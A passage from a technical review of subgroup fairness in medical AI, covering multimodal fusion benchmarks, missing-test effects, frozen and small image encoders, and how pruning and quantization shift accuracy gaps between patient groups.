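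They also found that sensitivity gaps were larger than false positive gaps in nearly all models, including the Transformer. They take this to mean that the models mainly fail by missing disease in some groups. Sample size may explain part of the pattern. In a group of 100 patients of whom 20 are sick, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for a sensitivity of 40%, but only about 3 points for a false positive rate of 10%. Chance alone would therefore produce larger gaps in sensitivity.

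Sensitivity gaps are also hard to compare between models that flag different shares of patients. If one model finds 20% of the sick patients in one group and 16% in another, the gap is 4 points. A model that finds 40% and 32% has a gap of 8 points, even though it misses fewer sick patients in both groups. The fusion methods in CareBench probably differ in the share of patients they flag, because their F1 ranged from 0.186 to 0.381 while their AUPRC ranged only from 0.446 to 0.495. Setting every model's threshold to give the same overall sensitivity would make the gaps easier to compare.

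*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same hospital as CareBench but also compared patients by age and sex. Its models used frozen encoders to extract features from chest radiographs and radiology reports, combined these with features from the structured record, and trained a simple classifier to predict death in hospital or a stay of more than three days in intensive care. AUROC was similar for men and women but fell with age. It was also lower for Hispanic patients when predicting death, and for Asian patients when predicting length of stay.

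Adding the images and reports did not make these models less fair. Yu and colleagues divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's for the share of patients flagged and for the true and false positive rates, and these ratios remained stable. This does not directly contradict CareBench, which measured race gaps for diagnoses instead. Adding the images also barely changed the predictions, so it could not alter a gap much. AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.880 for death and from 0.841 to 0.843 for length of stay.

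### InfoReg and AUG

Two of CareBench's most accurate methods, InfoReg and AUG, are designed to counter modality imbalance, in which the stronger input reduces the training error so much that the other input's encoder learns too little. In CareBench, the stronger input is usually the patient record, which contains 48 hours of measurements.

InfoReg slows down the stronger input's encoder early in training. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, estimate how much an encoder is learning from the average squared size of its gradient, the correction it receives:

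T = average of ‖g‖²

If T is rising quickly and the encoder's input predicts better than the other one, InfoReg adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (α/2) × ‖w − w_previous‖²

Here w stands for the encoder's current weights and w_previous for its weights after the previous pass through the data. The penalty grows as the weights move further from w_previous. The factor α grows with the input's lead, so the same change in weights brings a larger penalty for a more dominant input. The penalty disappears when T stops rising quickly.

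Huang and colleagues tested InfoReg on video clips of people expressing emotions. After ordinary joint training, the video branch alone classified 35.1% of the clips correctly. Doubling the training time raised this only to 35.4%, so longer training alone was apparently not enough for the weak branch to catch up. With InfoReg, the video branch reached 49.7%, and the combined model's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 71.9%.

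AUG instead strengthens the weaker input. Jiang, Huang and Yang (2025) describe it in *Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion*. It uses boosting, in which each new classifier learns to correct the error left by the earlier ones. If the first classifier gives a sick patient a 0.6 probability of disease, the next one learns to supply the missing 0.4. During training, AUG adds classifiers to whichever input is giving worse predictions.

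When Yin and colleagues ranked all 17 models on each of the 25 diagnoses, InfoReg had the best average rank (4.6), followed by AUG (4.8), compared with 6.0 for late fusion. They conclude that dealing with imbalance matters more than a sophisticated architecture. However, average AUPRC was only slightly higher than with late fusion, by 0.006 for InfoReg and 0.004 for AUG.

Better accuracy did not mean smaller race gaps. Both methods had larger AUPRC gaps than the Transformer, and InfoReg, which had the highest AUPRC, also had larger gaps in the other three measures. Both methods improve the use of the weaker input on average without accounting for patient groups, so the patients who benefit may already belong to the better-served group. Testing the image encoder separately in each racial group, before and after balancing, would show which groups benefited.

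Zubair and colleagues report sensitivity at 90% specificity for two other balancing methods used to detect glaucoma. Their data are pairs of eye images, or eye images with clinical notes, so the results may not apply to tabular data.

| | Men | Women | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two eye images, features joined | 62.1% | 56.6% | 5.5 points | 4.7 to 6.4 |
| Two eye images, balanced with CGGM | 69.2% | 62.5% | 6.8 points | 2.2 to 11.3 |
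| Eye image and notes, features joined | 66.9% | 63.0% | 3.9 points | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Eye image and notes, balanced with OGM | 70.5% | 65.0% | 5.5 points | 4.4 to 6.5 |

Balancing was associated with higher sensitivity for both sexes and a slightly larger gap between them. Sensitivity rose in all three racial groups in both datasets, but the race gap hardly changed. The intervals are too wide to establish that the sex gap grew, and they reflect differences between six training runs, not the uncertainty from a limited number of patients. Balancing can reduce accuracy. On chest radiographs with front and side views, where most patients lacked the side view, OGM's average AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.787 for the best model that simply joined the features.

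### Where the clinical data enter the network

Two models that use the same clinical data can have different subgroup gaps, depending on where the data enter the network. In *DuetMoE*, Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,500 prostate MRI examinations from three hospitals, labelled RUMC, ZGT and PCNN, which they treated as the subgroups. The clinical data were the patient's age, prostate volume, PSA (a blood marker for prostate disease) and PSA density.

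DuetMoE contains eight small networks called experts in each processing block. Each hospital has its own router, which selects two experts for each location in the image. Clinical data added before the router can influence which experts it selects, while data added at the expert input affect what those experts calculate. The full design uses the data at both points and retrieves different clinical information for each expert, based on the image features that expert receives.

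The table shows the PI score, which is the mean of AUROC for detecting significant cancer and average precision for locating lesions. The last column is the best hospital's score minus the worst's.

| Design | RUMC (160 cases) | ZGT (70) | PCNN (71) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.651 | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.215 |
| dMoE, an earlier design with a router per hospital | 0.647 | 0.671 | 0.423 | 0.248 |
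| Clinical data before routing | 0.659 | 0.607 | 0.390 | 0.269 |
| Clinical data at expert input | 0.649 | 0.620 | 0.442 | 0.207 |
| Separate clinical data for each expert | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.418 | 0.268 |
| Separate clinical data plus a routing hint | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.414 | 0.263 |
| Full DuetMoE | 0.688 | 0.637 | 0.457 | 0.231 |

Adding clinical data before routing widened the gap, and PCNN, the lowest-scoring hospital, scored 0.390. Adding them at the expert input narrowed the gap slightly, and PCNN scored 0.442. The full design gave PCNN its highest score in the table, 0.457, but RUMC gained more, so the gap was still wider than with images alone. ZGT scored slightly lower than with images alone.

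Adding clinical data before routing may have done worse because each router learns from a single hospital's patients, and the two smaller hospitals may have had too few for their routers to learn how to use the extra data. RUMC supplied 800 of the 1,500 examinations and the other two hospitals 350 each. When clinical data entered before routing, RUMC's score rose slightly and both smaller hospitals' scores fell.

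These differences could easily be due to chance. Only 22 of PCNN's test cases had significant cancer, and the 95% interval for its score in the full design runs from 0.310 to 0.616. Although the full design has the highest PCNN score in the table, it found only 4 of that hospital's 22 cancers (18.2%) at 90% specificity, while dMoE found 7 and a standard network called 3D ResUNet found 8.

Tian and colleagues repeated most of the comparison on a non-diagnostic task, outlining the area to be treated with radiotherapy on CT scans of 420 patients with prostate cancer. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and the doctor's, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap between the best and worst hospital was 0.133 with images alone, 0.102 with clinical data added at the expert input and 0.104 with the full design. Adding clinical data at the expert input gave the smallest gap on both tasks,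 although they did not test adding it before routing on the second one.

### Missing inputs and unequal access to tests

CareBench's comparison of racial groups left out the 19,798 stays without a radiograph, about three quarters of the total. Yin and colleagues did measure accuracy across all stays, replacing missing image features with zeros for methods that require both inputs. On all stays, InfoReg's AUPRC advantage over the Transformer shrank from 0.023 to 0.009, and six of the 14 fused models did worse than the Transformer.

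Yin and colleagues' AUPRC results for the 25 diagnoses give limited support to their argument that models need special designs to benefit from incomplete data. Four of the eight methods designed for missing inputs had a lower AUPRC than the Transformer, compared with two of the six methods not designed for them. When the researchers gradually removed radiographs from complete stays, InfoReg and AUG lost accuracy more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, even though only DrFuse and M3Care were designed for missing inputs.

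M3Care estimates a missing image's features from patients with similar records. For a patient from a small group, most of the similar patients may come from other groups, so the estimate may be less accurate. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models* (Muneer and colleagues, 2026), a review of cancer models, describes combining separate predictions as robust to missing inputs. CareBench's late fusion joins features rather than predictions, so it does not have this advantage.

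Missing inputs can create a gap even if a model treats patients with the same data alike. If losing an input costs every group the same amount of sensitivity, the resulting gap is

gap = difference in the share of patients missing the input × sensitivity lost without it

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% with a scan and 60% without one. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B lack a scan, sensitivity is 78% in A and 72% in B. An evaluation restricted to patients with scans would show no gap.

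Expensive tests are especially likely to be missing for some groups. *The Multimodal Paradox* (Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues, 2025) lists financial limits, incomplete medical records and restricted access to specialised tests as reasons for missing data. Patients without good insurance may decline a scan they would have to pay for, and those who live far from a large hospital may never be offered one. When patients move between clinics, their test results may be in another clinic's records.

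A missing test can also distort a model's estimate of how ill a patient is. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect disease, so a model may learn that patients without the test are usually healthy. If patients in one group go untested because they cannot afford the test, the model will underestimate their risk. Columns that mark missing values help a model distinguish a missing result from a normal one, but they also make this error possible.

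Sampath and colleagues studied the effects of adding inputs during training and of missing inputs during use. They used two emergency department datasets, one to predict hospital admission and the other to predict admission to intensive care within 24 hours. Their system converted every input, including radiographs and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), into text before combining the features. Accuracy rose steadily as they added inputs.

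Adding inputs affected fairness differently in the two datasets. In the first, the gap between the shares of White and non-White patients flagged widened. Sensitivity initially fell, then recovered when the researchers added diagnosis codes and information about how the patient arrived. In the second, both the share flagged and sensitivity rose, which the researchers interpret as an improvement in fairness. But higher rates in both groups do not necessarily mean a smaller gap between them.

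In the first dataset, the starting point also exaggerates the effect of adding inputs. With radiographs alone, the model had an AUROC of 0.513, close to chance, and predicted admission for almost every patient. It therefore had almost no sensitivity gap between the racial groups, so almost any useful addition would create one.

Sampath and colleagues simulated missing data by randomly withholding inputs from the trained models. They report that even a small share of missing inputs reduced accuracy and fairness in both datasets. They present these trends in charts, without confidence intervals in the text. Every patient had the same chance of losing an input, so the experiment does not measure the gap that arises when one group has less access to a test.

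*Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* shows that training can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy. Its compact model combines a smartphone photograph of a skin lesion with up to 21 clinical fields, such as age, the lesion's diameter and family history. The model has 9.7 million parameters, compared with 89 million in the larger model it was trained to imitate, and runs about six times as fast on an ordinary processor.

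During training, the compact model sees a random selection of each patient's fields, from nearly all of them to almost none, while the larger model always sees the complete record. The features combine as

combined features = image features + gate × clinical features

where the gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much the clinical data contribute. The gate never reduces the image features, so the image remains fully available if the clinical data are missing.

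When trained on incomplete records, the compact model had a balanced accuracy of 0.784 with all clinical fields available and 0.706 with none, a loss of 7.8 points. When trained only on complete records, it scored 0.801 with all fields and 0.435 with none, a loss of 36.6 points. If the share of patients lacking all the clinical fields were 30 percentage points higher in one group than in another, and the loss were the same in both groups, the accuracy gap between them would be about 2 points for the model trained on incomplete records and 11 points for the one trained only on complete records.

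That calculation is hypothetical, because the paper gives no results by age, sex, skin type or any other subgroup. The paper also removes fields at random, whereas in the original dataset the same patients probably lack several fields at once. It therefore does not test whether the model works equally well across groups when patients' records are incomplete.

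## Audits of small, large and frozen image encoders

A small image encoder reduces the computation needed to run a diagnostic model, and freezing a pretrained encoder reduces the computation needed to train one. Either choice might harm some groups of patients more than others. Most researchers who tested this used image-only models, though one audit also included patient records. Some small networks have very large performance gaps between groups, but larger encoders do not reliably have smaller gaps.

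### Small networks for skin images

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Larger The Fairer?*, observed that larger networks are typically fairer. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise five skin diseases and compared accuracy on light and dark skin. Their unfairness score is

U = sum over groups of |accuracy of the group − overall accuracy|

With two groups, overall accuracy lies between the two groups' accuracies, so U equals the gap between them. The last row of the table shows a network that Sheng and colleagues designed for small devices.

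| Network | Storage | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet 0.5 | 3.6 MB | 78.1% | 45 points |
| MobileNetV3 | 5.8 MB | 80.4% | 33 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 8.5 MB | 81.1% | 23 points |
| ProxylessNAS (M) | 10.7 MB | 81.3% | 31 points |
| MnasNet 1.0 | 11.9 MB | 80.7% | 29 points |
| ProxylessNAS (G) | 20.6 MB | 83.2% | 27 points |
| FaHaNa | 1.6 MB | 81.3% | 20 points |

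The two versions of MnasNet fit the observation, since the larger one has a gap of 29 points and the smaller one has a gap of 45. Across model families, however, size predicts the gap poorly. MobileNetV2 has a smaller gap than three networks that need more storage, and the smallest network in the table has the smallest gap.

The gap may also have little to do with skin colour. The light-skin images came partly from ISIC 2019, a collection of magnified photographs taken with a dermatoscope, and the dark-skin images came from two other dermatology collections, so a network could do worse on the dark-skin images because of differences in cameras and lighting. Training MnasNet 0.5 on five times as many dark-skin images narrowed its gap from 45 to 23 points. Sheng and colleagues stress that this is still wider than the 18-point gap of ResNet-18, a larger network trained without the extra images.

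To find a small network with a small gap, they used a search algorithm that proposes designs and learns from a reward. A design that is too slow or too inaccurate gets −1, and any other design gets

reward = accuracy − U

This reward can favour levelling down. Suppose 80% of the images show light skin, and a network correctly classifies 85% of those and 65% of the dark-skin images. Its overall accuracy is 81%, its gap is 20 points and its reward is 0.61. If accuracy on light skin falls to 75% and accuracy on dark skin stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 73%, the gap narrows to 10 points and the reward rises to 0.63. Only the minimum accuracy that the builders set can rule this out. The network they found, FaHaNa, has slightly higher overall accuracy than MobileNetV2 and a smaller gap, so it must be more accurate on dark skin, and levelling down cannot fully explain the smaller gap.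 FaHaNa also runs almost six times as fast as MobileNetV2 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Like Reparameterization of Heterogeneous Pyramid Receptive Fields in Efficient CNNs*, also designed an efficient network with fairness in mind. They argue that small networks usually apply filters of one size and so miss lesions of other sizes and shapes. During training, each of their layers applies square, narrow and rectangular filters of several sizes and adds up the results. Convolution is linear, so for an image X and two filters W₁ and W₂ of the same size,

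X ⊗ W₁ + X ⊗ W₂ = X ⊗ (W₁ + W₂)

After training, the builders can pad all the filters to the largest size and merge them into one, so the finished network takes little computation to run. In their main comparison, on retinal photographs, Wu and colleagues measure fairness by expected calibration error. That error covers all patients together, so the comparison does not show that the design narrows subgroup gaps.

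Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of size more broadly in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They compared four depths of the same design, ResNet-18, 34, 50 and 101, on seven datasets. Two of these, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick-17k, are medical and contain images of skin lesions to classify as benign or malignant. The other five contain photographs of people or birds. They found that depth had weaker or less consistent effects on fairness than the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

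Their results for ResNet-18 show that a small effect of depth would be hard to detect. On HAM10000, overall AUROC was 0.884, and the gap between patients under and over 60 was 0.041, with a standard deviation of 0.021 over five training runs. A deeper network would have to change the gap by roughly 0.03 for the difference to stand out from this variation. When only the optimizer was changed, the average gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.053.

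Tan and colleagues also tested CLIP, a large general-purpose model, on HAM10000 without any training on skin lesions. Its age gap was 0.041 as well, so the two models look equally fair if only the gaps are compared, but CLIP's overall AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing.

### Frozen encoders of three sizes

Lotfinia and colleagues compared a wider range of encoders on far more patients. They froze 13 public encoders and trained a logistic regression classifier on each encoder's features for each disease or finding it was tested on. For radiographs, they paired nine encoders with 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. The other 16 models detected skin cancer or glaucoma. None of the models used patient records.

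The radiographs with recorded race came from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and from Stanford (CheXpert). The table shows the gap between the best and worst racial groups' values within each hospital.

| Race differences in 117 chest models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, models with a significant difference | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, median difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC, median difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
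| AUROC, median difference needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| False positive rate, models with a significant difference | 107 | 54 |
| False positive rate, median difference | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| False positive rate, median difference expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In the median Boston model, one racial group had 12 more false alarms than another per 100 radiographs without the finding. At Stanford, the difference was 6. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all the hospitals, AUROC did differ significantly by race in 40 models. These differences probably came from differences between the hospitals, since the racial groups were unevenly spread across them.

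Three of the nine chest encoders were versions of DINOv3, which its developers trained on general photographs without labels. The small, base and large versions have about 21, 86 and 300 million parameters and produce 384, 768 and 1,024 features. For all three, the race difference in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals, was significant for 12 or 13 of the 13 findings, and no race difference in AUROC was significant in either hospital. Choosing the large version would therefore not have removed the gaps. These counts show only that the gaps were too large to attribute to chance, so their size may have differed between versions.

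The small version's AUROC for lung lesions also differed between men and women in a repeat analysis that compared patients within the same hospital and type of view. This was the only significant sex difference among the 91 models analyzed, and it was barely significant (corrected p = 0.049).

One way to test whether limited capacity causes a gap, described in the theory section, is to compare encoders of different sizes from one family. Here, larger encoders did not remove the race gap, which is evidence against limited capacity as its cause. But the test is incomplete because only the classifier was trained on the patients' data. A small encoder trained directly on that data might still work better for the larger group.

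An encoder with random weights, which was never trained, gives stronger evidence. Its features still reflect simple image properties, such as brightness, that a classifier can use. The race difference in false positive rates was significant in all 13 models that used this encoder, with a median of 0.093, compared with 0.092 for the public encoders. The gap in these 13 models cannot depend on anything the encoder learned.

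Lotfinia and colleagues also pretrained 22 encoders to test whether the pretraining method matters. Giving every racial group the same number of training images did not help. The race difference in false positive rates changed significantly in 15 of 78 comparisons, rising in 7 and falling in 8. Training on pairs of radiographs and written reports raised overall AUROC by a median of 0.043 and 0.048 compared with the two other training methods, and it often raised AUROC in the worst-off racial group too. It also reduced the race difference in false positive rates in 51 of the 54 cases where that difference changed significantly, but a gap persisted with every encoder.

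Size and high accuracy have not closed gaps in other audits of foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many tasks. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with an ordinary convolutional network on 243,331 chest radiographs and found that fairness gaps remained. *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) examined six models and found a trade-off between overall performance and fairness.

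*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared a vision-language foundation model with radiologists on 666 chest radiographs. The model was as accurate as the radiologists, but the share of disease it missed differed more between groups. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, overstate the certainty. A rank-sum test on 666 images cannot produce values that small, so the test probably compared repeated resamples of the same images.

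### Larger classifiers on the same frozen encoder

Developers who freeze an encoder can still choose how much to train on top of it. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three options for Rad-DINO, an encoder pretrained on chest radiographs. The simplest applies a linear classifier to the encoder's final summary of the image. The second adds a small network with 598,280 parameters. The third, attention pooling, has 37.8 million parameters. It collects features from four layers of the encoder and learns which parts of the image matter for each disease.

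Gupta and colleagues trained all three on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on eight labels, including pneumonia and "no finding". They resampled the test set so that each group had equal weight and kept its original disease rate.

| AUROC | Linear classifier | Small network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Lung lesion | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
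| Recognising Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |
| Recognising Asian patients | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.943 |

Adding parameters to the classifier improved the diagnosis of every condition but had no consistent effect on subgroup gaps. For example, attention pooling narrowed the race gap for lung lesions but widened it for pneumonia. Only the gap between view types, such as front and side, tended to shrink as the classifier grew. The linear classifier, which needs the least compute, had the most extreme gaps.

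Many of these changes could be due to chance. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests on radiographs from the same hospital, chance alone produced a median race gap of 0.046 in AUROC. Gupta and colleagues used only AUROC, so they did not measure gaps in error rates at a shared threshold, where Lotfinia and colleagues found most of the race differences.

The last two rows of the table show how easily another classifier could recognise a patient's race from the features. Attention pooling made race easiest to recognise, yet its race gaps were not consistently larger. Race was hardest to recognise when Gupta and colleagues pooled only early layers of the encoder, but some of the largest gaps appeared there. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding, in models trained on the original labels, that group information in the features is not in itself evidence of harm.

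### Three frozen encoders on chest CT and patient records

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2023) published *INSPECT*, a dataset of 23,248 chest CT scans and health records from 19,402 Stanford patients at risk of pulmonary embolism. Two abstracts, *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* and *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, appear to describe the same audit, which used this dataset to test three encoders pretrained on medical images, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. The auditors froze the encoders and trained classifiers to detect embolisms and predict seven later outcomes, including death and readmission.

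Freezing the encoders reduced accuracy. The three encoders reached an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.684 for embolism, compared with 0.721 for Huang and colleagues' image model, whose encoder had already been trained on other embolism scans. A larger classifier did not help, since logistic regression beat every small neural network for MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, by 0.014 and 0.021 respectively. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on radiographs, perhaps because they had 332,249 training images, whereas INSPECT has 18,945 training scans.

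On all eight tasks, performance differed more by age than by race, ethnicity or gender. The encoders missed 63% to 80% of the embolisms in patients aged 18 to 40, which was 32 to 45 percentage points more than in patients aged 75 to 90. INSPECT's standard test set includes 389 patients aged 18 to 39. If the auditors used that set, and if 18% of these patients had an embolism, as in the test set overall, the miss rate for young patients would be based on about 70 people. Its standard error would be 5 or 6 percentage points, so chance could not explain such large gaps.

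With MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, AUROC among young patients was 0.508, barely better than guessing. MedSigLIP's image encoder has about 400 million parameters and BiomedCLIP's has fewer than 90 million, so the larger size did not prevent the low AUROC in this group.

*MedImageInsight* (2024) reports a fairness check of its encoder, done before release, with AUROC by sex and by age band for findings such as rib fractures. Such a check can show that the encoder ranks patients in a group poorly, but only for the diseases the check includes.

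Adding the patient record to the frozen CT features barely changed the audit's results. AUROC rose by at most 0.003, except for BiomedCLIP's readmission predictions, where it rose by 0.017. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* concludes that fusion cannot make up for weak image features.

Huang and colleagues got results on the same dataset that contradict this. They took a weighted average of the predictions from their image model and two record models, with weights learned on validation patients.

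| AUROC | Image only | Better record model | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.771 |
| Death within one month | 0.794 | 0.923 | 0.924 |
| Readmission within one month | 0.549 | 0.773 | 0.782 |

The record alone predicted death and readmission far better than the image did, so a model that gains almost nothing from the record is probably not using it well. One of Huang and colleagues' record models had been pretrained on Stanford health records, and the other counted how often each medical code appeared in a patient's history. The audit may have used a weaker representation of the record or a less suitable way of combining it with the image, so its results don't show whether a good record model would help the young patients whose embolisms the image model misses.

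The auditors also tried to narrow the age gap with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network predicts the patient's age from the features and training penalises the main model when the prediction is accurate. For MedImageInsight, this reduced the gap in missed disease from 0.333 to 0.069, while overall AUROC fell by 0.011. For BiomedCLIP, the reduction was not statistically significant. The auditors suggest that training can separate age from disease only if the encoder's features are rich enough, but they compared too few encoders to establish this.

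The smaller gap helps young patients only if the model now finds more of their embolisms. The gap could also have shrunk because the model now misses many more embolisms in older patients, which is called levelling down. The small fall in AUROC does not rule this out.

### Race gaps at the threshold and age gaps in the ranking

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check each group's threshold before retraining a model. The INSPECT audit describes a gap that no threshold can fix. The two conflict only if all subgroup gaps have the same cause.

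The racial gaps in the chest radiograph results are consistent with a shift in scores between groups. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 28% of radiographs without the finding in White patients and 13% in Hispanic or Latino patients. They also detected 70% of the disease in White patients and 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients. As described in the theory section, a shift in scores would raise both rates in the same group. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds for each group, so it is unknown how well these would work in practice.

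Lowering the threshold would help little for young patients on INSPECT. The model's AUROC for this group is 0.508, so it gives sick and healthy patients almost the same scores. To find 70% of the embolisms, it would have to flag roughly 70% of the healthy young patients as well.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results by age resolve most of the conflict. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 chest models, and false positive rates did in 116. Age can therefore affect both ranking and error rates, even in the study that found no significant race differences in ranking.

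Part of the contrast between race and age may come from sample size. The smallest racial group had 552 test patients across all hospitals, while the smallest age band had almost 5,000. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the sensitivity of their test by adding random noise to one group's scores. When the noise produced a typical AUROC difference of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time, so a real race difference of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence for sex is firmer because both groups were large and a difference of about 0.035 would have been significant. In four of the five datasets with recorded sex, no model had a significant sex difference in AUROC.

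Age differences can also cause gaps between other patient groups. Within hospitals, 59 chest models had a significant difference in AUROC between patients with different types of insurance. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the radiographs in the Medicare group but 28% in the group with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, no insurance difference in AUROC remained significant, although differences were also harder to detect in these smaller groups.

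Several factors could explain why ranking differs by age. Ageing changes the body and the mix of diseases, so the same sign may be informative at 30 and ambiguous at 80, or the reverse. On INSPECT, only 15% of the training patients were under 40, so the classifiers had few young patients with embolisms to learn from. The labels may also be less accurate for some ages, since Huang and colleagues generated them from radiologists' reports with a language model. Younger patients are not always at a disadvantage. AUROC fell with age in Yu and colleagues' intensive care models, and Raumanns and colleagues' skin lesion models worked best for younger patients.

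The audit cannot yet separate these causes from the effect of freezing the encoders. Testing Huang and colleagues' image model on the same scans would allow a direct comparison, because its encoder was trained on embolism scans. If it ranked young patients much better than chance, the frozen features would be the likely problem, and freezing an encoder to save a hospital money would mainly harm young patients.

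## Experiments on pruning, quantization and distillation

Developers can reduce the computation an accurate model needs by pruning it, quantizing it or training a smaller model to imitate it. Researchers can then test the original and compressed models on the same data to see which groups lose accuracy. Apart from a few on speech or text, the experiments in this section used images alone, and some of the best known used photographs of celebrities or everyday objects. In most of them, average accuracy did not reliably show how compression affected individual groups.

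### What average accuracy can hide

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compressed networks that sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, which let them separate its effect from variation between training runs. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 50 such classes. Removing 90% of the weights raised the number of affected classes from 170 to 637. Rounding the weights to 8 bits affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method.

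A year later, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, compared groups of people. Their network recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and pruning 95% of its weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. They emphasise that the false positive rate rose by a relative 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women, and they link this to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. In absolute terms, however, the rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed slightly. The gap between age groups widened, from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points for false positives and from 3.1 to 4.6 points for missed blond hair, with older people worse off in both cases.

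In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) pruned models that detect 19 or 20 findings on chest radiographs. They trained 30 networks on each of two datasets, then pruned them. Average performance did not fall significantly until they had removed 65% of the weights on one dataset and 60% on the other. Performance on rare diseases fell earlier and more severely. The more common a disease was in the training data, the more pruning it generally took to lower its average precision by a fifth (the rank correlation was 0.61 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other).

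Holste and colleagues also picked out the 5% of radiographs on which the full and heavily pruned models disagreed most. The five rarest diseases were 3 to 15 times as common in these radiographs as in the rest. This result concerns diseases rather than patient groups, but pruning would harm a patient group in the same way if its members more often had rare diseases, or if the group was rare in the training data, as the pruning bound in the theory section suggests.

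### Rounding weights to 8 and 4 bits

Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, measured what quantization does to patient groups in models that classify images of skin lesions. Each filter in a network has its own set of weights, and their method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With b bits,

step = largest absolute weight in the filter ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

The rounding step is the largest weight divided by 127 for 8 bits, or by 7 for 4 bits. If the largest weight is 0.70, the 4-bit step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.20 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. The 8-bit step is about 0.0055, and the same weights become 0.243 and 0.039. Rounding to 4 bits sets every weight smaller in magnitude than half a step to zero, so it also acts as a kind of pruning.

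The table shows average accuracy, followed by the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. The groups are female, male and unknown sex on ISIC 2019, and skin types on Fitzpatrick-17k. DeiT-Tiny and TinyViT are compact transformers.

| | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, DeiT-Tiny | 81.3% / 0.8 points | 81.3% / 0.7 | 81.4% / 5.7 |
| ISIC 2019, TinyViT | 84.8% / 4.4 | 84.6% / 4.8 | 53.3% / 9.1 |
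| ISIC 2019, ResNet50 | 76.8% / 2.7 | 76.4% / 1.3 | 57.8% / 13.9 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, DeiT-Tiny | 53.0% / 12.1 | 53.0% / 12.0 | 45.5% / 10.6 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, TinyViT | 56.3% / 12.6 | 55.5% / 12.0 | 3.0% / 1.9 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, ResNet18 | 50.6% / 12.9 | 50.5% / 13.0 | 23.4% / 8.9 |

Eight-bit quantization changed little: average accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points, and no gap grew by more than 0.4 points. The effects of four-bit quantization varied widely between models. With DeiT-Tiny on ISIC 2019, average accuracy stayed the same, but the gap grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points because the best group's accuracy rose by about 3 points and the worst group's fell by about 2. A developer who checked only the average would have seen no reason to reject this model. With ResNet50, every group lost accuracy, but the worst group lost 24 points and the best about 13.

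On Fitzpatrick-17k, all three gaps narrowed under 4-bit quantization because performance fell more for the better-served patients. TinyViT has a gap of only 1.9 points because it misclassifies 97% of the images, whatever the patient's skin type.

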